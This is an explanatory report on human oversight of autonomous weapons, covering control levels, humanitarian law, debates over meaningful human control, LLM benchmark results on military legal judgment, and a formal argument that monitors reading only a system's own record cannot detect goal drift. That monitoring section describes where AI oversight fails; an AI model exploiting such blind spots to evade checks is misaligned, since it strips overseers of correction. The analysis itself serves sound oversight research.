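# Human Oversight of Autonomous Military Systems: Judging and Correcting Them by Ethical Norms

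## What oversight covers beyond performance monitoring

Human oversight of autonomous military systems means that people judge what a system does, and the goals people have given it, against law, ethics and the purpose of the operation, and have the power to change or stop it. The subject is older than computers. A naval contact mine explodes when a hull touches it, without anyone giving an order, and states agreed on rules for such mines in 1907. Armed forces now use far more capable machines, including drones that search an area for a target and dive onto it, guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and software that sifts intelligence and proposes targets.

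The people who run autonomous military systems monitor performance by counting hits and misses, timing responses and logging breakdowns. Every force needs this monitoring, but it shows only whether a weapon works as specified, and a weapon can work exactly as designed and still kill people whom the law protects. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Richard Moyes, treats predictability and reliability as the main measures of whether a machine still functions as its makers intended, but adds that these qualities cannot ensure human control by themselves. Control also depends on which outcomes people want, which they want to avoid, and what else is present where the machine will operate.

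### Weapons that attack and software that advises

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that sensors pick up heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the outline of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not choose the particular object it will hit, or the exact time and place. The weapon need not use artificial intelligence. Mines fit the definition, as do some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target to crash into) and the close-in guns that defend ships. The definition excludes missiles that steer themselves to a target the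 user has already picked.

The ICRC reports that most autonomous weapons now in use attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, and that a human operator can nearly always intervene. Armed forces are developing them for more kinds of targets and places.

Governments have not agreed on how to define an autonomous weapon. The United States has used the broad definition since 2012. *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark's written evidence to a British parliamentary committee, contrasts it with the British government's narrower test, under which an autonomous system must be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any existing weapon could pass that test, so the Ministry of Defence could easily say that it operated no autonomous weapons. The broad definition is more useful for oversight because it covers weapons that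 already exist.

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes targets or actions, which people then approve or reject. It does not fire weapons, and the ICRC treats it separately from autonomous weapons. In practice the difference can be small, because an officer who approves every proposal within seconds has left the choice of target to the software. The underlying tendency is automation bias, in which people follow a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Roff and Moyes start from the premise that pressing a "fire" button in response to a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, is not human control in any substantive sense.

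### Five levels of control

People often describe the human role by its place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not attack until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation.

The shorthand "in the loop" is crude because it covers both an officer who searches for a target herself and one who clicks "approve" on a list. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* uses a finer scale, adapted from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey with changes to levels 4 and 5.

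| Level | What the program does | What the person does | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Selects no targets | Selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere; part of the default |
| L2 | Suggests alternative targets | Chooses which to attack | Everywhere; part of the default |
| L3 | Selects targets | Must approve before the attack | Planned strikes on known military targets; settings such as deserts or high seas with no civilians present |
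| L4 | Selects and attacks targets | Supervises, and can override or abort | Purely defensive weapons, such as shields against rockets and shells |
| L5 | Selects and attacks targets to meet mission goals | Sets the goals beforehand, then takes no further part | Nowhere, unless limits of space and time are so tight that the choice of target is still a person's |

Humans are in the loop at L1 to L3, on the loop at L4, and out of the loop at L5. Decision-support systems fall under L2 and L3, while autonomous weapon systems in the broad sense fall under L4 and L5.

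Each level describes a use of a weapon, so the same weapon can appear at several levels. Suppose an operator fires a salvo of homing missiles at a particular line of enemy tanks, and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as L1 because a person chose that line of tanks. They judge the British Brimstone missile differently when it searches for targets inside a "kill box" the operator has marked out. The operator believes the box contains valid targets, but the missile selects them. They call this a borderline case but decline to make an exception for it.

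The scale ranks how tasks are divided between human and machine, but not how well people perform theirs. A supervisor at L4 who understands the situation and has time to abort may exercise more control than someone at L3 who approves targets without the information to judge them. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore add training and design requirements so that operators know where the system tends to fail and can understand why it proposes a target.

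### The three rules of war

People judging an attack need a standard other than the machine's specification. International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, provides the three most relevant rules.

The principle of distinction forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. Soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are also protected. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Families fleeing in trucks of the same shape could trigger it.

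Proportionality forbids an attack if the attackers expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Bringing down an apartment block full of people to destroy one parked army truck would break this rule, even though the truck is a lawful target.

The rule of precautions requires a force to take constant care to spare civilians, including every feasible step to check a target and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If the force can choose between a weapon too fast for anyone to stop and one that leaves time to cancel the strike, the rule may require the slower one.

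In the ICRC's view, none of the three can be reduced to a formula, and people have the duty to apply them. Before activating an autonomous weapon, a commander has to assess every strike it might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. Armed forces also have their own rules of engagement, which are orders on when and how their members may use force. These can be stricter than the law.

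### Three kinds of failure

An attack can go wrong in three ways that call for different remedies. The labels used here are this report's own and have no legal standing. In a performance failure, the system does not do what people set it to do. In a specification failure, it does what they set it to do, but their instructions or data misstate what they wanted. In a norm failure, it does what they wanted, but what they wanted breaks the law or the values that bind them.

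Suppose planners give a drone a list of 100 buildings, all marked as barracks, and it hits 98 of them. Its accuracy in the monitoring report is 98 per cent. The two misses are performance failures, and engineers can check for known causes such as a faulty sensor, jamming or bad weather.

Suppose ten of the 100 targets were apartment houses that an analyst had wrongly listed as barracks. Accuracy would still be 98 per cent, because the figure measures only whether the drone struck where the list sent it. At most two of the apartment houses could be among the misses, so between eight and ten of the 98 "successful" strikes would have hit civilian buildings, and the accuracy figure would not show this. Better performance could make this worse, since a drone that hit all 100 targets would hit all ten apartment houses.

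Checking the damage afterwards may not reveal the mistake either. If the assessors work from the same list, they will look for a destroyed building at each address and find one. They need evidence that does not come from the list, and they need to know its date, since a hotel that houses troops one week may have only guests the next.

Now suppose the list of 100 barracks is correct, but the commander accepts up to thirty civilian deaths per building, even though many of the barracks are almost empty and losing them would barely weaken the enemy. The drone again hits 98. It followed its orders, and the orders matched the planners' intent. Yet anywhere from none to all 98 of the strikes could have broken the rule of proportionality. Counting the dead would not settle how many did, because the legal test concerns what the attackers expected before they struck. Reviewers would have to reconstruct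 the civilian harm and military advantage that the planners foresaw for each strike, and an accuracy log contains neither.

Engineers can repair a performance failure. Fixing a specification failure requires going back to the list and to whoever compiled it, and only those with authority over the orders can correct a norm failure. Real cases will often combine these failures. If ten entries in a hundred are wrong, staff may have skipped checks that the rule of precautions requires, in which case a breach of the norm caused the bad data. Performance also matters legally, since the ICRC points out that the law already prohibits a weapon that nobody can reliably direct at a military target.

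Enemark describes a real weapon that raises the same difficulty, the Israeli-made Harpy. This loitering munition flies over a large area until it detects an enemy radar, then crashes into it. Its makers limited how long and where it can operate. But it apparently cannot call off its own attack if people unexpectedly come near the radar, and its users cannot always do so remotely. Judged only on performance, a Harpy that destroys the radar has succeeded even if it also kills a passer-by.

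### "Meaningful human control" and why its content is disputed

The best-known term for what oversight should secure is "meaningful human control", the demand that people keep enough understanding of, influence over and responsibility for a weapon's use of force. The phrase entered the debate in April 2013 with *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons law. The occasion was the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to Article 36's notice *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). Amoroso and Tamburrini found the same phrase in an earlier article on robotic warfare by T.K. Adams, from 2001/2002.

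British ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control. In a 2011 note, however, the Ministry of Defence called it "only a small technical step" to let a drone fire based on its own sensors, and thought this could be lawful. The campaign group Article 36 replied that someone always sets the parameters of a mission, so "human control" in that sense does not rule out any weapon. For each individual attack, it asked that the operator and planners have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects, that a person take a positive action to start the attack, and that those who assess the information and carry out the attack be accountable for the outcome.

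Much of the later disagreement arose because "meaningful human control" was left undefined. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that "meaningful" is a placeholder for a definition that governments still have to work out. This helped the phrase spread among states with very different positions, but it also let them use it to mean different things. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that speakers had dropped the reference to individual attacks, leaving it unclear whether they meant control over the weapon, over its selection and attack functions, or over each attack.

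Views also differ on how much control is enough. The Dutch government held that commanders could exercise it at the planning stage. Amoroso and Tamburrini find this too permissive for weapons that search for targets of opportunity, particularly among civilians. But they also reject a single strict rule for every weapon, because it could outlaw rocket defences that few people object to. Enemark looks instead for signs that control is genuine, including time to intervene, no excessive trust in the machine, and a person who could fairly be blamed. Some philosophers propose two conditions, called tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and tracing requires that its conduct can be traced to a person who understands it and its moral significance.

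Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, doubts that Article 36's three elements form a distinct standard. She argues that the law already requires the information, that demanding a positive action before each attack sacrifices the speed that makes autonomy attractive, and that accountability comes after the attack and so does not affect how the weapon behaves. Her objection about speed is fair, but it does not show that the control is unnecessary. Her objection about accountability is weaker because, as Roff and Moyes note, people who expect to answer for an attack have a reason to plan it more carefully.

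Trabucco also says that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control, which Article 36 conceded in 2013. The ICRC holds that the rules nonetheless presuppose human judgment in context. These views are compatible, but they leave much to negotiate, including the wording. American policy refers to "appropriate" human judgment, while *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group's final report affirms the need for both control and judgment but, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), omits an earlier reference to ethical considerations.

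### Recalibration and the steps of oversight

Judging a system is of little use if nobody then changes it. Recalibration here means that people deliberately change a system's goals, limits, data or conditions of use after judging its conduct against norms. Technicians calibrate a sensor by bringing it back to its specification, but recalibration may require changing the specification itself. In the drone example, people would remove the ten houses and change how analysts confirm a barracks, or lower the level of civilian harm that the orders allow. Roff and Moyes add that when the user's goal changes, people must align the system with the new goal and be able to see that the change took effect.

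The Brimstone missile is a practical example of something close to this. An earlier version worked only in autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement for the campaign in Afghanistan. Amoroso and Tamburrini recount that in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement to modify its missiles so that a person could select the target by laser. The reason was this conflict with the rules of engagement, not a complaint about accuracy.

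Oversight as a whole has five steps. Their order matters because reviewers without an agreed norm for judging an attack can only compare it with the specification.

1. Set norms. Governments, commanders and lawyers decide which rules and values bind the operation, and turn them into orders and into goals for the system.
2. Limit use. They restrict the targets, the area, the duration and the situations in which anyone may activate the system.
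3. Judge attacks. People assess strikes before and while they happen, and refuse or stop those that would break the norms.
4. Review harm. After an attack such as the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, investigators establish what the weapon hit, who suffered, and which kind of failure led to it.
5. Correct. Those with the authority to do so recalibrate the system, or withdraw it from use.

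## Whether machines can judge their own conduct by ethical norms

Every step of oversight described above leaves the judging to people. People are slow and scarce, and armed forces buy autonomous systems partly to avoid waiting for them. If a machine could keep its own strikes within the law and ordinary morality, human oversight would be needed only until engineers had built one.

Critics who say that no machine can judge its own conduct by ethical norms may mean any of three things. The codification argument is that nobody can write moral judgment down as instructions, so nobody can program it. The structural argument is that a system that scores itself against a goal cannot learn from the score whether the goal is right. The dignity argument is that a person has to decide whether to kill, even if a machine would decide just as well. Evidence against one of these arguments may not count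 against another. For example, a weapon that passed every exam in the law of war would weaken the codification argument but not the dignity argument.

### The codification argument and proportionality

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published a well-known form of the codification argument in 2015. A blog post, *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), lays it out in steps:

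1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if people can codify moral judgment, that is, reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgment.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

Purves and his co-authors focus mainly on step 2. They cite John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, "cases would inevitably turn up" in which applying it mechanically would seem wrong. They also cite Jonathan Dancy, who denies that general principles are part of moral judgment at all. Other philosophers hold the milder view that a person needs judgment even to apply a principle. On any of these views, a list of rules is not enough for moral judgment.

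Proportionality is a good test of machine judgment because it requires weighing unlike things. Suppose a programmer writes h for the civilian harm that a strike will probably cause and a for its military advantage, and forbids the strike whenever h is greater than k × a. Harm is hard to estimate, but it can at least be counted. The value of a depends on the commander's plans. Destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal on the eve of an offensive and almost nothing an hour before a ceasefire. No treaty states the value of k, which sets how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. The programmer can choose a value for k and add a rule about ceasefires, but a case will come up that the rule does not fit.

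This makes the rule hard to write down. But commanders cannot state k either, and they still make these judgments. Step 1 is weak because a machine might also learn to judge without a stated rule. *Should we stop killer robots* points out that a programmer who uses machine learning supplies sample cases and a method for generalising from them, and never has to spell out the principles. In 2015 that was mostly a promise. Developers now train language models on vast amounts of human writing, so any ability those models have to handle legal questions does not come from an exhaustive list of rules.

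A machine that learns proportionality from past decisions will reproduce what those decision-makers found acceptable, including their mistakes, and it will have the least guidance in cases unlike those it learned from. These are serious problems with the data, but they do not establish the barrier in principle on which the codification argument depends.

Purves and his co-authors have a second argument. They grant that a machine might make fewer mistakes of fact, timing and execution than a soldier. The blog post imagines a slow soldier of sound moral judgment who picks a morally wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgment that does so 5 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, that is 200 wrong targets against 50. Their main reply is that just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how people may fight, requires combatants to act for the right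 reasons, and the machine has none. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who follows the rules without caring why they exist. This objection no longer depends on codification and would apply even if the machine's choices were perfect, which makes it similar to the dignity argument.

### Arkin's case for robots that behave better than soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin had already used the comparison with human soldiers to answer the critics in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* summarises his main point: human combatants commit war crimes alarmingly often, so a robot has to do better than the average soldier but does not have to be perfect. A robot is never frightened, angry or exhausted, and its designers can make it hold fire when in doubt because its owners can accept losing it. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor",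 a component that would block unlawful strikes. He counted telling targets apart among the "daunting problems" that remained.

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, has given the fullest recent defence of this position. Heller (2023) attacked the idea that autonomous weapons are unacceptable because they are not human, and Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answered his critics. He argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon can obey the law there at least as well as human soldiers would. Heller thinks machines may pass this test fairly soon in the air and at sea, but allows that they may take decades to pass it in close fighting in dense cities, or may never do so.

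Heller also argues that the law of war needs less human judgment than critics suppose, because it mostly follows a "machine logic" of visible signs. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he does not intend to fight. A soldier who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Frightened people can follow such rules because they do not have to judge other people's intentions, which they do badly. Heller admits exceptions, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

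This is a strong reply on distinction, but his examples hardly address proportionality. He notes that soldiers may attack a tank carrying the wounded, "subject to proportionality", but proportionality cannot be judged by looking. For example, no visible feature of an apartment house determines how many deaths in it would be excessive.

The legal scholar Marta Bo objects that good statistics on human targeting errors do not exist, and that accuracy on a test sample is weak evidence of accuracy in new circumstances. Heller replies that test conditions are a problem for soldiers too, since no army can train people under a realistic fear of death. He calls the lack of statistics a legitimate concern but thinks that psychological studies and records of shooting accuracy partly address it. But under his own rule, the state has to prove that its weapon is at least as lawful as its soldiers, so missing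 figures on the soldiers count against using the weapon.

Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt offer a different defence of autonomous weapons in *Taming the Killer Robot*. They think a complete ban makes sense only if military AI can never incorporate ethical principles. For its use to be ethical, they say, designers must start from sound moral goals, the technology must be good enough to meet them, and decisions to deploy it must follow the norms of just war. Better AI helps with the second condition, but people still set the goals and decide on deployment, so even this defence relies on a good deal of human judgement.

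### What tests of current models have found

Researchers have begun to test how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, handle such questions. Because these models do not steer weapons like the Harpy or the Brimstone, the results are more relevant to the codification argument than to weapons in service.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed military test, gave nine models 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with countries and places disguised, and asked for a course of action. The scenarios included human shields, cultural sites, and military targets next to protected buildings. The tests ran in January and February 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

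| Model | Type | Lawful decisions where a legal limit applied | Applicable limits the model named | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Large, closed | 92.0% | 90.4% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Large, closed | 88.5% | 84.1% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Large, closed | 85.0% | 82.5% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Large, open | 82.2% | 78.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Large, open | 79.0% | 75.4% | 2.9% |
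| Llama-4-Maverick | Large, open | 75.6% | 70.1% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Small | 38.5% | 30.2% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | Small | 35.0% | 28.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Small | 31.0% | 25.4% | 1.5% |

Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of all violations, ahead of attacks on protected sites (27 per cent) and indiscriminate attacks on civilians (19 per cent). The small models often approved strikes on hospitals and showed no sign of recognising that the law protects them. The large closed models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when several military aims competed. The codification argument is therefore right about where the models are weak. Still, the 92 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that machines cannot, in principle, make legal judgments.

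In the study by Li, Wang and colleagues, three experts in military law turned each legal principle into a checklist. For proportionality, the checklist compared expected advantage with anticipated harm in light of precedents. Three AI models, all among the nine being tested, then marked the answers against the checklists. The researchers limited the markers to checklists because they regard normative legal reasoning as a known weakness of such models. A high score therefore means agreement with the experts' codified view. The checklists do not prove McDowell wrong about whether experts can codify proportionality, because the experts wrote them for a fixed set of scenarios that they had time to study, and his claim was about cases that nobody has foreseen.

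All nine models behaved lawfully a little more often than they named the relevant legal limit. The two percentages have different bases, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models sometimes gave lawful advice without identifying what made it lawful. Arkin could accept that, but for Purves and his co-authors it raises the same problem as the sociopathic soldier.

A model's refusal to respond is weak evidence of moral judgment. All the closed models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused scenarios set in post-Soviet Eurasia, where the violence was comparable. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute this to developers' filters.

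Hardware is a further limit. The small models ran on a laptop with a powerful graphics chip, as a stand-in for equipment in the field, and took about half a minute per decision against a target of five seconds. Compressing the models by storing their internal numbers less precisely saved some time, but it cut the share of Llama-3.2-3B's decisions that were lawful from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. A weapon cut off from a data centre would have to rely on a small model running on similar hardware. These results are a reason not to deploy such weapons now, but faster chips and better small models could change that.

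Another military benchmark shows that distinction is much easier to test than proportionality. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) measures how often a model selects purely civilian targets, and treats any figure above zero as a sign of illegality. For infrastructure with both civilian and military uses, it records only how often a model selects it. A high figure for this infrastructure means that someone should have carefully assessed proportionality and precautions. The benchmark cannot make that assessment, so a high figure alone does not prove a breach.

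Results outside the law of war are weaker. In *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested models on human rights scenarios annotated by lawyers and other professionals, including their ability to propose remedies. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.339 to 0.577, and accuracy on individual tasks from 0.025 to 0.774. These figures are not directly comparable with those from *WARBENCH*, but their wide spread is a reason not to treat 92 per cent as evidence of general legal competence.

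The scenarios in the legal part of *WARBENCH* also gave the models the facts, an advantage that soldiers rarely have.

### A shooting that both sides can claim

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of Rangers, elite US Army infantry, through the mountains of Khowst in Afghanistan. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls that they were twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight and had taken several casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

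Ramos concludes that in close ground combat, AI should inform such decisions but never make them. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, and that a system that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. But he thinks AI is structurally unable to make judgments such as whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

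Arkin's supporters can read the same story as support for their view. Ramos had elite troops, air support, good communications and a conscience, and still got it wrong after twenty hours of fighting, which would not have tired a machine. Ramos's side can answer that all the information supported firing, so a machine given the same reports would have had the same grounds to fire and would have done so sooner.

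One shooting cannot settle whether humans or machines make fewer mistakes. Human judgment was present and failed, so the episode is weak support for the view that human judgment prevents such errors. It is also unclear whether a rested decision-maker would have chosen differently on the same evidence. A system could have flagged a contradiction only if it had a source that contradicted the others, perhaps a reliable fix on where friendly troops were. The platoon had no information from outside its existing reports, and the structural argument starts from that kind of gap.

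### The structural argument

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, published in October, give this problem a formal treatment. They are writing about AI systems in general, not weapons. Some person or institution, the "principal", has the authority to set the system's goal, G. The system keeps an internal record of everything it reads, does and logs. "Drift" means that the goal in that record, applied in the real environment, has departed from G. A monitor inspects the record and certifies whether drift has occurred. The result rests on two premises:

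- A1: two permitted runs of the system can leave exactly the same record, although drift has occurred in only one of them.
- A2: the monitor reads nothing but the record.

Both runs leave the same record, so a monitor that reads only that record gives the same verdict on both and must be wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. Only information from outside the record can distinguish the runs, and the point where it enters is called an "anchor". For example, someone who reads only a scientific paper with a made-up reference sees a plausible author, title and year, and has to search the literature to find out that the work does not exist. Similarly, if the drone with ten apartment houses on its list of barracks logs only coordinates and impacts, its record of hitting an apartment house looks just like its record of hitting a barracks.

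The proof is short and sound, so its conclusion depends on the premises. Whether A1 holds depends on what the record contains. A drone with a good camera might log washing on the balconies, and the two records would then differ. Li, Liu and colleagues accept that better instruments, a clearer goal or a more restricted environment can remove the ambiguity. A2 is a design choice, since engineers can connect a monitor to other sources, such as an up-to-date register of hospitals. The standard for "certifying" is also severe, because it requires being right about every permitted run, which no human reviewer manages either. A monitor may do well enough if it only has to be right nearly always.

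No algorithm can examine every possible system and decide whether it will keep its goal forever. A system could, for example, simulate another program and switch goals if that program ever stops. Predicting the switch in every such case would require solving the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no computer can do in general. This is a reason to keep checking a system while it runs, but not a reason to prefer a human officer to a computer as the checker, since nobody supposes that humans can solve the halting problem either.

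Checks can be further apart as systems improve. If a system gets each decision right with probability at least p, given that the earlier ones were right, it gets L decisions in a row right with probability at least p^L. To keep that above a target τ, the longest permissible stretch between checks is

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the illustrative values that Li, Liu and colleagues use, L* is 13. Raising p to 0.99 gives 68. A target of 0.5 would be absurd for lethal force, however. To have 99 per cent assurance that a whole stretch is right, a force would need a check after every ten decisions even if the system got each one right 99.9 per cent of the time. And p is only as good as the evidence for it, which has to come from the setting where the system will operate.

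The argument so far does not require a person, since Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that sensors, data and automated verifiers can supply the outside reference. They also cite a pooled analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Their case for human involvement rests on a separate premise that the AI in question serves human purposes, so the authority to set and revise its goals must trace back to people or institutions. This is a claim about legitimacy that their mathematics does not establish, although it is nearly true by definition for systems defined as serving people.

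A machine's score for following its goal does not measure whether the goal is right, which is the more important question for military oversight. A drone that keeps to its commander's limit of thirty civilian deaths per building earns the same score whether that limit is lawful or grossly immoral.

A machine need not depend on that score alone. A language model that can name 90 per cent of the legal limits in a scenario could plausibly object to the figure of thirty. It would then be applying a second standard, the law as its training presents it. Someone has to decide whether that standard is sound and whether it overrides the commander's. Another AI could review that decision, but its own standard would need the same scrutiny. The reviews end only when a person or institution with the authority to choose a standard does so and answers for it. People have no special access to the right standard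 either, and a headquarters that judges itself by the number of targets destroyed is no better than the drone at seeing what that measure leaves out. Li, Liu and colleagues leave it to society to decide whether the principal's standard is legitimate.

### The dignity argument

Some critics object to autonomous weapons regardless of how well the machines decide. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) collects several versions of this view. The philosopher Peter Asaro calls for a ban "as a matter of the preservation of human morality, dignity, justice, and law". Human Rights Watch says that letting "killer robots" make life-or-death decisions conflicts with human dignity. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, holds that police use of unmanned systems to deliver force violates the dignity of the people it is used against. Heyns (2017) calls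 the new possibility "death by algorithm" and stresses that a robot's autonomy is not comparable to the kind that makes humans free moral agents.

Asaro's position depends little on error rates. Even if a machine could tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, he would have it only advise the soldier and leave the decision to kill to a person. In his view, the law imposes a duty to deliberate about the lives at stake, and a calculation does not fulfill that duty even when its result is correct.

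Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, argue that killing is morally meaningful only for humans. They say that machines have no conception of the value of life or the horror of a violent death, while the laws of war assume agents who have one, however flawed those agents are. *Crimes of Dispassion* adds that autonomous killing dehumanises the people who use the weapons as well as their targets, because routine and official authorisation wear down moral restraint. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, treats agency as part of dignity and links human control to the importance of choice.

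Critics of autonomous weapons have had difficulty saying what is wrong with these weapons and not with others. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* observes that the concept of dignity is disputed, and that supporters of a ban have not agreed on a property that all autonomous weapons share, that no other weapon has, and that always violates dignity. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, concede that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a combatant is killed by a machine or by a human. Two of the three are critics themselves, having also written the codification argument.

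Heller argues the point further with the example of "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot into an area without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic answer that such a soldier still understands what it is to kill a person and can take responsibility for it. The distinction is fair, but the officer who activates an autonomous weapon understands this too. Schwarz and Renic also doubt that setting up a system whose particular actions nobody can foresee amounts to deciding to kill in the moment, and ask whether enough human agency is present in both cases. That is a question of degree, so a tightly limited weapon might be acceptable where a free-ranging one is not.

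Heller's main objection is that a ban on grounds of dignity would apply even if the machines killed fewer civilians. In the example of the soldier and the machine, a supporter of the ban must either accept 150 more wrong targets in every 1,000 attacks or admit that preventing such errors can outweigh dignity. Heller is also unpersuaded by the argument that only humans can show mercy. He says that sparing lawful targets can have bad consequences, and that soldiers in combat feel fear and anger as well as compassion.

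Defenders of autonomous weapons need not rely on counting lives. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that using the weapons is permissible under the assumptions of just war theory, which does not simply add up harms and benefits across people. Rejecting Heller's calculation therefore does not by itself justify a ban.

### What stronger AI would change

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, refuse to put a time limit on their position because some of their arguments will always apply. The argument that ethical norms cannot be codified is probably not one of them. The claim of impossibility already looks weak, and the remaining objections concern current shortcomings: machines judge proportionality poorly, small models fail badly, and there is little evidence from real combat. These are good reasons to keep machines from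 judging attacks today, especially in cities, but each could weaken with the next generation of models.

The dignity argument would still apply however much the technology improved. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends it to campaigners partly because "technological fixes" threaten it less than they threaten objections about distinguishing civilians from soldiers. But no test result could count against the argument, so it persuades only those who already accept that killing requires a human decision. Even Purves and his co-authors, who consider their objection strong, accept that large enough gains in safety could outweigh it.

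The structural argument holds in a narrower form than its title suggests. Stronger AI will need fewer checks, and machines can carry out many of those that remain. But it will still need outside information wherever its own record is ambiguous, and its score will still not show whether the goal was right. A future model may well propose a better limit than thirty deaths per building, but someone with authority over the operation would still have to adopt it.

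## Testing whether a system's behaviour follows human reasons

A commander can give a drone a lawful goal and then lose sight of what it does, with a poor radio link and nobody steering. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that people can still control such a machine if two conditions hold. The machine must respond to their reasons (tracking), and someone involved must understand it and recognise their own responsibility for what it does (tracing).

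The two conditions come from a theory of personal responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. They hold that a person is responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may know that he should help someone in the street but be unable to leave the house, because his phobia does not respond to that reason. A brainwashed woman responds to reasons, but they are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and apply the same two conditions to the people, software and machinery together.

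Engineers usually think of control in causal terms, as how much a controller can make a machine do. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that the philosophical account is mainly about whether the machine's behaviour changes when the controller's reasons change.

### Tracking

Tracking requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that writers on the subject use "reasons" to refer to goals, plans, norms, intentions and values.

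The system's behaviour has to follow both the facts and the human reasons. Suppose a commander relies on software to report whether there are children at a target. The software must report children if, and only if, they are there. If the people there turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons change, and the system's behaviour has to change too.

Tracking therefore concerns what a system would do in different circumstances, and a good record is weak evidence of that. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to separate wolves from huskies without a mistake. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was detecting the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

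A system can meet the condition without following human reasons perfectly, so people have to decide how reliably it must follow them. The reasons must be human, but they can be those of designers, commanders or legislators rather than the operator. People can also improve tracking without changing the software, by restricting where the system operates. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists tracks its makers' reasons better in a lane without cyclists, and a weapon that cannot recognise civilians tracks human reasons better in an area without civilians.

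### Tracing

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justly blame them for those effects.

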